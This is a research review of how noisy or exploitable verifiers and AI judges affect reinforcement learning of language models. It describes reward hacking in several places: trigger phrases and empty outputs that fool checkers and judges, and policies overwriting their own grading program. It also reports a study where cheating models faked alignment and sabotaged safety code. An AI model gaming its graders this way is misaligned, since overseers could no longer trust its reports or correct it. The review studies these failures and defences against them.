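The direct way to test the theory is to flip an accurate checker's verdicts at a chosen rate. Rad and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues did this. So did *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) and *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). The table shows some of their results. Scores are percentages of problems solved, except in Plesner and colleagues' rows, which give the average reward from error-free tests.

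| Study | Model and task | Noise | J | Clean score | Noisy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | p = 20%, q = 10% | 0.7 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | p = 0, q = 70% | 0.3 | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | p = 70%, q = 0 | 0.3 | 20.8 | 14.6 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | p = 30%, q = 40% | 0.3 | 52.8 | 52.6 |
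| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | p = 30%, q = 40% | 0.3 | 52.2 | 24.9 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | 10% of whole groups | 0.8 | 88.4 | 88.3 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | 10% of single answers | 0.8 | 88.4 | 86.3 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40% of questions | 0.2 | 75.9 | 72.0 |

Rad and colleagues' results follow the theory most closely. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on about 10,000 Python problems, five times at each setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems. After training, it solved 13.4% with J at zero and 0.16% with J at −0.1. Above zero, scores rose with J.

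At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, which tested even smaller Qwen models on grade-school mathematics, found the opposite. The standard deviation may explain both results. When a policy gets fewer than half its answers right, as in Rad and colleagues' experiment, false positives weaken GRPO's signal more than false negatives at the same rate. Above one half, the order reverses. Qwen models get many more grade-school problems right than hard programming problems.

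It is less certain that noise changes only the speed of learning. Every noisy run by Rad and colleagues was still below the clean one when training stopped at 1,410 steps, so they leave open whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up. In the grade-school study, the gap persisted when the policy wrote more answers per question, with sharply diminishing returns. That doesn't fully test "rate, not fate", which is a claim about more training steps rather than more answers per step.

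Most developers don't train until a policy stops improving, and many add a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the original model. The policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. Noise weakens the effect of the reward but not of the penalty, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the policy therefore settles at a lower accuracy, however long it trains. Rad and colleagues' equation gives the same result once it includes a penalty.

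El Mansouri and colleagues trained with a KL penalty for a fixed number of passes over the data, and random flips lowered their scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. The spread has little to do with J, since the same error rates barely lowered the score of Llama-3.2-3B but halved that of Qwen3-4B. Part of the loss may come from leaving out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word). According to Gupta and Joshi, restoring clipping in a short test raised the score under noisy rewards by about 6 points.

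### Flipping whole groups is gentler than flipping single answers

Plesner and colleagues compared different ways of flipping test verdicts at the same rate. The models they trained wrote Python programs, each of which had to pass three tests. One design gave each group of programs a 10% chance of having all its verdicts inverted, and another gave each program its own 10% chance. Group flips lowered Qwen3 8B's score at the final checkpoint by 0.1 points, and single-program flips lowered it by 2.1. For GLM4 9B, single-program flips lowered the score by 4.9 points and group flips did not lower it. Most of these settings had only one to three runs, so the gaps are rough estimates.

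The expected reward is the same in both designs, but a group flip reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, which exactly reverses the ranking. If 10% of groups are flipped, the 90% with correct rankings outweigh them. Single flips can also create differences in reward between equally good answers. If all eight answers in a group are right, a verifier without errors gives them equal rewards and the policy doesn't change. The same is true after a group flip, because the rewards are still equal. With single flips at 10%, there is a 57% chance that at least one answer loses its reward. If exactly one does, dividing by the small standard deviation gives it an advantage of −2.6, which pushes the policy strongly away from a right answer.

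With group flips, the average late score of Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 point of the clean runs at noise rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. There were only 90 test problems and three to six runs per setting, and the confidence interval at 20% noise includes a loss of 2.9 points.

Lv and colleagues also flipped whole questions, so their well-known result comes from the gentler design. They used PPO, which predates GRPO and compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. At 50%, the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts for J = 0. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

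Another of their experiments makes the 72% less impressive. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers, and accuracy still peaked above 70%. So most of the rise from 5% needed no information about which answers were right. The last few points do seem to depend on correctness, so it is better to judge the effect of noise against those, and a loss of 3.8 points is large by comparison.

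### Why wrong answer keys do more harm

Plesner and colleagues drew the flips afresh each time a question came up, so a question with inverted rewards in one pass usually had correct ones in the next. A mistake in an answer key, by contrast, stays the same throughout training. Zhu and Kang (2026) studied this case in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion than the flip experiments suggest.

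To train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Zhu and Kang started from a dataset in which earlier researchers had replaced the correct answers with supposedly wrong ones written by that same model. When they checked 20 of these answers by hand, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the original checker had failed to recognize some equivalent ways of writing the same answer. A fuller check with GPT-5 models removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

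Training on these problems, whose answer keys were all wrong, lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 9.0 points compared with training on clean data, and by 8.5 to 10.0 points on other competition problems. Rewarding the model only for putting its final answer in a box worked about as well. The average drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

Applying the J formula to each question separately shows why such errors are worse than random flips. With a wrong key, the checker never rewards the right answer, so q is 1 and J equals −p. If the key is a mistake that makes up 30% of the model's wrong answers, J is −0.3 for that question, and training makes the mistake more common. A dataset with 10% wrong keys may have a high average J even though J is negative on every question with a wrong key. Consistent with this, Zhu and Kang's policy received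 149% more reward on wrong keys than on clean ones, because it already tended to give those answers. It also explored less, and when given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

Answer keys made of random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 did even more damage, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. A policy can match such a key only by luck, and GRPO strongly reinforces these rare matches. If only one answer in a group of 16 is rewarded, it gets an advantage of 3.9, however poor its reasoning.

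The corrections for random errors didn't help. Zhu and Kang gave Cai and colleagues' forward correction the true noise rate, and it still brought no consistent gain. That rate is a single average, so it doesn't identify which answer keys are wrong. With half the keys wrong, the forward correction and four other modified algorithms all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data.

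Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. One researcher corrected each example and another checked the correction. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than after training on the originals. Slow, careful labeling was well worth the effort, at least for a dataset this small.

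### Why did random rewards improve Qwen?

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from rewards assigned at random, even though a policy should learn nothing when J is zero. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 points. Llama models and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse with random rewards. Qwen also made large gains from answer keys that were meant to be wrong, but Zhu and Kang later found many right answers in them. That flaw can't explain the gains from random rewards, which have three competing explanations.

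Shao and colleagues attributed the gains from random rewards to clipping, which limits each update relative to a token's current probability. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 10% can rise only to 12%, whereas a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching its limit. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping blocks more of the upward pushes on unlikely tokens, so the policy drifts towards what it already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to work through problems by writing code, which works well for it. On this account, tolerance to noise depends on the model's existing behaviour and the algorithm's settings, and there is no reason to expect it in a model whose existing behaviour is less useful.

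*Reasoning or Memorization? (2025)* attributes this to contamination, meaning that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that Qwen can't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox (2026)* likewise proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. If so, a model trained with noisy rewards can score almost as well on MATH-500 as one trained with correct rewards, without having learned much mathematics, and this could also explain Lv and colleagues' 72%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* adds that Qwen's official chat format lowers the model's score before reinforcement learning, so some of the reported gain probably comes from recovering that loss.

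*Exploration vs Exploitation (2025)* disputes both accounts. It finds the bias from clipping too small to provide a learning signal, reports gains on models other than Qwen, and argues that its own training data isn't contaminated. It argues instead that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the policy less varied. Giving its most likely answers more often makes a strong model more accurate, but may lead a weak one to settle on wrong answers. If so, reinforcement learning does tolerate random error in the reward, but mostly when it draws on abilities the model already has.

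*Probe with Participation Trophies (2026)* offers some support for this last view. It trained OLMo 2 with coin-toss rewards on questions made of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens. Neither the rewards nor the questions contained any information about right answers, so the instruction must have drawn out behaviour that the model already had. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

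The dispute matters beyond Shao and colleagues' experiment because Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. The simplest safeguard is a run with purely random rewards, which shows how much a model improves without any information about correctness. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, the model improved by only 0.6 points with random rewards and by 8.0 with clean rewards, so nearly all of the improvement with clean rewards came from the verifier.

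## When does a model learn to exploit the errors in a cheap reward?

Random errors in a reward only slow the policy's learning, because nothing in an answer predicts which mistakes will be rewarded. Exploitable errors depend on some feature of the answer, so the policy can learn to produce that feature instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this behavior reward hacking and the feature a trigger.

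A verifier might grade perfectly except that it accepts any answer containing a certain phrase. If one in a thousand of the policy's answers contains the phrase and is wrong, and each step uses 512 answers, as in R1-Zero's training, such an answer has a 40% chance of appearing in any given step. When it appears on a hard problem where the other 15 answers in the group get no reward, GRPO gives it a very large advantage because it is the only rewarded answer. The update makes the phrase more likely on other problems too, since the same weights produce every answer. The phrase is then rewarded on those problems, which makes it more common still.

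The phrase earns the reward on every problem. A right answer earns the same reward, but each problem needs a different answer, and an honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time. The table shows what happens if each step raises the odds of using the phrase by 5% and honest attempts don't improve.

| Step | Answers with the phrase | Average reward | True accuracy | Wrong answers that earn a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
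| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 47 | 1% | 21% | 20% | 1% |
| 142 | 50% | 60% | 10% | 56% |
| 236 | 99% | 99% | 0.2% | 99% |

An audit of 1,000 answers before training would find about one false positive. Almost nothing changes for the first 47 steps, and then the average reward climbs as it would in a successful run. During training, the policy raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 99%. J still stays above zero throughout, because the verifier never rejects a right answer. The theory of random errors would predict steady improvement in this case, but it assumes a fixed false-positive rate.

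In real training, the policy also gets better at solving problems honestly, which reduces the advantage of using the phrase. If the policy learns to solve 95% of its problems before the phrase spreads, the phrase can add little reward. On problems the policy can't solve, honest attempts don't earn the reward but the phrase does, so hard tasks are the most vulnerable to this exploit.

Grading more answers therefore averages out random errors but also makes triggers more likely to turn up. A trigger that appears once in a million answers has a 99.5% chance of turning up somewhere in R1-Zero's 5.3 million, but only a 0.2% chance in a run with 2,304 graded attempts, like the one that trained the robot planner. Slow, careful feedback is somewhat protected because there is less of it, even if it has the same flaw.

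### Planting errors in an accurate verifier

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an exact answer checker to see which ones a policy would exploit. They trained two models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. Training ran for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four answers to each. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 further problems.

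| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
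| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points, though OLMo's fell by 13.5 points when half its right answers went unrewarded. Both models stopped using the format that the checker rejected. All three planted false positives did much more damage. Even the 64.3% score with "Certainly" overstates the benefit of training, because the untrained Qwen model already scores 53.3% when it samples its answers less randomly.

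After about 50 steps, the models stopped learning from the checker that accepted near misses. By then almost every answer was close enough to earn a reward, so the rewards within a group no longer differed. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted errors by accepting only overestimates or only underestimates. That checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training but produced worse policies, especially for OLMo, probably because it pushed every answer in the same direction.

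The reward reinforced a whole way of answering along with each trigger word, which is why the outcome can be a plateau with one word and a collapse with another. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. A policy rewarded for "python" began to write code without running it and then made up the result.

To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They take all the outputs that contain the trigger, calculate the advantage that an accurate verifier would have given each one, and average the results. A positive value means that answers with the trigger are right more often than other answers to the same question. They then ran about 60 more training runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

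| Trigger phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The harm depends on how often the trigger phrase appears at the start of training and on whether the answers containing it tend to be right. A common phrase that accompanies wrong answers does the most harm. A less common one can be almost harmless, because right answers displace it before it has been rewarded often. A phrase that accompanies right answers spreads along with them, and once every answer contains it, the policy is rewarded whether or not its answers are right. All the phrases started in between 5% and 15% of answers, so these runs can't show what happens with a trigger that is a thousand times rarer.

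How reliably the trigger earns a reward also matters. When "python" was rewarded only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy ignored the trigger. This fits the idea of a competition, since honest attempts earn more than a trigger rewarded half the time once they succeed more than half the time. An already fine-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, and the flaw did not harm it. Repeat runs with three random seeds gave the same pattern as the main experiment, as did a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

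Systematic false negatives were much less dangerous, but models sometimes got around them in odd ways. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Accuracy still improved in both cases, but with a delay.

Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with an accurate one every 10 steps, which turned the plateaus into delays but only slowed the collapse. Preventing the collapse took an accurate verifier every 2 steps, so at most half of the accurate grading could be skipped. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to include it in correct answers. The faulty verifier then rewarded every answer, so the policy learned only from the steps with the accurate verifier.

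### Exploits that nobody planted

Ordinary AI judges also have triggers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one when a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B judged each response by comparing it with a reference answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When they tested the trained model on 5,000 other questions, 94% of its responses were the same short opening phrase with no solution after it, and the judge accepted about 90% of these.

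On ordinary responses, this judge gave the right verdict 94% of the time on a public benchmark for judges and agreed closely with human graders. When Zhao and colleagues gave it ten kinds of meaningless response, it accepted them 67% of the time on average. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family accepted 13%, and three models from OpenAI and Anthropic accepted between 6% and 15%. The larger judge may do worse because it solves the problem itself and then compares the reference answer with its own solution, ignoring the response. One result supports this explanation: removing the question from the judge's prompt cut its acceptance rate on grade-school mathematics from 88% to zero. The team also trained new judges on 20,000 additional examples of empty openings marked as wrong. These judges accepted almost none of the meaningless responses, but the team did not use them to train a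 policy.

Repeated runs are needed to show how common the problem is. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B ten times on each of two sets of mathematics problems, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge rewarded at least 200 wrong answers out of the 8,000 produced, which is a low bar at 2.5%. Five of the ten runs on competition problems collapsed, as did three of the ten on grade-school problems. In the worst run, the judge rewarded 5,629 wrong answers. Across all 20 runs, 88% of the wrong answers it rewarded were empty.

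A model can start exploiting reward errors suddenly, and a training run that looks healthy at step 100 may still fail. In one run Li and colleagues traced, the policy wrote coherent solutions for the first 150 steps and was producing empty strings by step 170. In other studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, exploitation began tens to hundreds of steps into training. When researchers planted eight biases in AI judges, policies exploited six, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

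Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the judge on examples of responses that had fooled it. With this hardened judge, no run collapsed on either problem set, and the average number of false positives on competition problems fell from 655 to 42. The policy's true accuracy on those problems was 19.0%, up from 15.4% with the original judge. Two of the ten runs still ended in very short outputs. A larger policy, with 7 billion parameters, exploited the original judge less because it could solve more of the problems. Its three runs had 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold for collapse.

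Testing a judge before training can mislead in either direction. General-Verifier, a specialized judge, accepted fewer than 4% of wrong responses when Li and colleagues attacked it with strings that had fooled other models. Yet all five training runs that used it collapsed, because when a response broke off early, it made up an answer and then marked that answer correct. Another judge, Omni-Judge, failed the same test almost completely on mathematics, but training did not collapse because the policy never produced the strings that fooled it. The damage depended on which of a judge's errors the policy triggered during training, which the test did not measure.

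Some false positives share no pattern that a model could learn to exploit across tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky (2026)* examined programming tests with gaps that let wrong programs through on particular tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that the gaps raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. The share of reward that came from wrong programs did not grow over 800 steps. A gap in one task's tests is of little use on any other task, which probably explains why the policy did not learn to rely on such gaps.

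### Overoptimization in reward models

The problem is older than AI judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it for the reward models used in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true score. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on its labels and then optimized a policy against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell.

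They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which is zero for the original policy and grows as the policy's outputs become less like the original's. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score follows one of two formulas. The first is for reinforcement learning, and the second is for best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest:

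true score (reinforcement learning) = d(α − β log d)

true score (best-of-n) = d(α − βd)

α measures how much the policy gains from the proxy at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

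Random error alone would not produce this fall. Suppose a proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any gain in the proxy's score is then a gain in the true score, so the true score rises more slowly but never declines. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to features such as length, which correlate with quality in the training data but not when the policy takes them to extremes. The labels contained no errors, since the large model always marked the answer it scored higher as the better one. The exploitable errors came from how the proxies scored answers unlike those in their training data, so accurate labels alone do not make a reward model safe to optimize against.

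With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher true scores and less exploitation. Training on the same comparisons four times did not help, but using four times as many new ones helped substantially. Larger proxies were also harder to exploit. A KL penalty acted much like stopping the training early, and did not raise the policy's true score at a given distance from its starting point.

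In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) calculate that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If every comparison is relevant to the question at hand, 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit on the gain by only about 40%. The safe amount of optimization, measured by KL divergence, grows with log M, so a developer who optimizes harder without adding data eventually reduces the gain.

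Their experiments covered 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted well even when noise had flipped a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. They also used the true score to find the best stopping point, which a developer usually can't do.

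The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true score. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in score and may have made it worse.

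Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might break down once models could actively manipulate the reward. Models have since done this in experiments by Wu and colleagues, reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, where policies could overwrite the program that graded them. The policies' first attempts failed and they went back to solving problems, but later attempts succeeded. One small model eventually hacked in 99.9% of its outputs and solved 1.2% of the problems. A smooth curve fitted to the early part of that run would not have predicted this outcome.

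### Does the damage spread beyond the task?

Most of this research measures harm only on the task the policy trained on. Gupta and Joshi report one exception, from Cai and colleagues' work on noisy verifiers. In that work, Llama-3.2-3B's score on a test of school science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9% when the verifier's errors went uncorrected. The policy had not learned to trigger those errors, so the result shows that a faulty reward can damage other abilities, but not that exploitation caused the damage.

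Hacking can also pass from one model to another. Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models to imitate worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Of eight models that had not seen these solutions, two learned to hack, but their true reward only levelled off. Removing the solutions with a low true reward kept the models from inheriting the hacking. A policy trained with a cheap reward can therefore pass hacking on to later models if developers train them on its outputs without checking those outputs again.

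Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) provides the most worrying evidence. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to those rewards. It faked agreement with its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious actors, and tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

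Three remedies worked in that study: stopping the cheating itself, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. With the last remedy, the model still cheated but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared, which suggests that the harm came partly from what the model learned to associate with cheating. Because the researchers supplied the information about cheating, the study doesn't show how often the same thing would happen without it.

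### Does the error rate matter at all?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, false positives that the policy can trigger cause plateaus or collapse, and systematic errors that it can't trigger tend to do limited or gradual damage. This explains how a judge with 94% accuracy could ruin a training run even though a policy could learn from a checker that flipped 40% of its verdicts.

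The error rate still provides some information. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But accuracy on a fixed set of answers can't reveal a trigger that none of those answers contains. They therefore recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking an accurate reward alongside the training reward.

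The evidence behind the survey's conclusion is narrower than its 58 studies might suggest. The distinction between random and systematic errors comes from Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, and several central results depend on one random seed or one pairing of policy and judge. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning. No study trained agents on long tasks with imperfect verifiers, although audits have found that such verifiers can be fooled.

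The survey's heavy reliance on Qwen models could also skew its results. Both models that collapsed after imitating hacked solutions were Qwen models, while Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking after the same preparation, so other families may exploit a faulty reward less readily. Few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and it is hard to say whether larger ones would hack more or less. A more capable policy has less need of a trigger because it solves more problems without one, but it can also produce a wider range of outputs, including triggers that a small model would never produce.

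## Can AI judges replace human raters?

No program can check open-ended work, such as a summary or a reply to a patient, so the feedback has to come from human raters or an AI judge. Developers care about which one trains the better policy for the money.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe how to get preferences from a general-purpose language model. The prompt gives instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and then the text and two candidate answers. It ends with "Preferred Response=", so that the natural next token is 1 or 2. They take the probabilities of those two tokens and rescale them to add up to one. They then repeat the query with the answers in the opposite order and average the results to offset position bias, which was strongest in small judges. If a judge gives an answer 70% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the label is 60%.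 Their judges also agreed with human raters more often after writing out their reasoning.

In the standard version of RLAIF, a reward model learns to reproduce these percentages and then grades the policy, as in RLHF. The developer pays the judge only for the initial comparisons. But the reward model has learned from the original policy's answers, so its scores become less reliable as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues' alternative, direct RLAIF, has the judge rate every new answer from 1 to 10 during training. If P(i) is the probability that the judge assigns to rating i, then:

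score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

A judge that is evenly split between 7 and 8 gives a score of 7.5, which Lee and colleagues then rescale to between −1 and 1. Direct scoring avoids the stale reward model, but the policy may learn to exploit the judge's own errors.

### The first comparison with human feedback

RLAIF began with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's method of judging answers against written principles. People compared answers for helpfulness, an AI judge compared them for harmlessness, and a reward model learned from both. The resulting policy beat one trained only on example answers. But as Lee and colleagues point out, the study didn't compare AI labels with human ones.

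Lee and colleagues ran that test on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The policy was a small model from Google's PaLM 2 family and the judge was a much larger one. They trained one reward model on the judge's labels and another on human labels for the same data. Human evaluators then graded the two resulting policies and a baseline trained without reinforcement learning.

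| Human evaluation | RLAIF | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred RLAIF to RLHF 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. At Banerjee and colleagues' more recent prices, human labels cost about 130 times as much as AI labels.

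The size of the judge mattered less than one might expect. When the judge was as small as the policy, evaluators still preferred the trained policy's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, and this rose to 74% when the small judge scored summaries directly. On helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model that training started from. Its direct scores still produced a policy that evaluators preferred to the baseline 66% of the time, so the model could evidently recognize better answers than it usually wrote.

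Human evaluation of this kind can't detect small differences. If evaluators preferred one policy 52% of the time, it would take about 2,400 comparisons to distinguish that from an even split. In the harmlessness test, evaluators marked each reply only as harmless or harmful, so a policy could score well by refusing to help. Evaluators also see only the finished text. If the judge rewards a confident false statement and the evaluators don't notice that it is false, the error doesn't count against the policy.

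Length is one known shared weakness. Both methods produced longer answers than the baseline, which may have swayed the evaluators. Both still beat the baseline after Lee and colleagues corrected for length, but on the Reddit-based SHP data, neither method showed a meaningful improvement after the same correction.

### How much does a cheap judge cost in quality?

In September 2026, some of the researchers who had flipped the verdicts of programming tests compared real judges. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and PRBench, a set of finance and legal tasks. Experts had written a rubric for each task, with 11 to 18 criteria on average. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of those decisions.

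Plesner and colleagues screened 52 models and chose 12 as training judges. They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the medical tasks, and only the largest on finance and law. Three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, graded the trained policies and supplied the reference verdicts for measuring each judge's accuracy. The table gives the results on the hard medical tasks, with policy scores out of 100. A dash marks a missing result.

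| Training judge | Agreement with reference judges | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 34 | 31 | 26 |
| GPT oss 120B | 82% | 31 | – | 20 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 28 | 26 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 32 | 32 | 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 34 | 31 | 27 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 32 | – | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 76% | 29 | 29 | 22 |
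| Ministral 14B | 72% | 29 | – | 21 |
| Mistral 4 Small | 66% | 27 | – | 20 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 29 | 22 | 19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 21 | 12 | 3 |
| No training | – | 16 | 15 | 8 |

A judge's agreement with the reference judges only roughly predicts how well the policy it trains will score. GPT oss 20B agreed with the reference judges far more often than Qwen3 Next 80B did, yet the 8B policies they trained scored almost the same. Six of eight judges produced policies that scored within a point of one another on the full set of finance tasks. GPT oss 120B had the second-highest agreement on those tasks, but its policy scored seven points lower.

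A judge's price also poorly predicts the quality of the policy it trains. Grok 4.20 cost about ten times as much as Gemma 4 26B in the screening test, but the 8B policies trained with the two judges were about equally good. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, $99.70 with GPT-5.5, $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $0.08 with GPT oss 20B. A medical training run needs about 96,000 graded answers, which at these rates would cost about $12,800 with Opus and $43 with Gemma. Opus used about four times as many tokens as Gemma, so most of the difference comes from the price per token.

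Plesner and colleagues call Gemma 4 26B the balanced choice. Across all three subjects, both difficulty levels and all three reference judges, the 8B policies trained with it scored an average of 1.0 point out of 100 below the best policy that any training judge produced. They achieved 95% of the available improvement, and grading cost 98.8% less than with the reference judges. However, Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the results, so the one-point gap is probably optimistic for a developer who has to choose in advance. Picking the cheapest judge with at least 80% agreement, usually GPT oss 20B, lost 2.7 points on average. On the mixed set of easy and hard medical tasks, it lost 6.2 points and achieved less than half the available improvement.

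Small policies did worse on that mixed set. Seven of the 11 judges that trained the 1.7B policy left it with a lower score than before training. One of them, LFM2 24B, reduced the policy's replies to about one token. The most puzzling failure came from Qwen3 8B, which agreed with the reference judges 77% of the time but still ruined policies of all three sizes. Self-grading can't fully explain this, because Qwen3 8B was grading its own answers in only one of those runs. Plesner and colleagues did not find the cause.

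No policy was trained with the reference judges because that would have cost too much. The experiment therefore shows that cheap judges can match moderately expensive ones, but not whether Opus would have trained a better policy. Most settings were run only once, so gaps of a point or two may be due to chance. The policies were also small.

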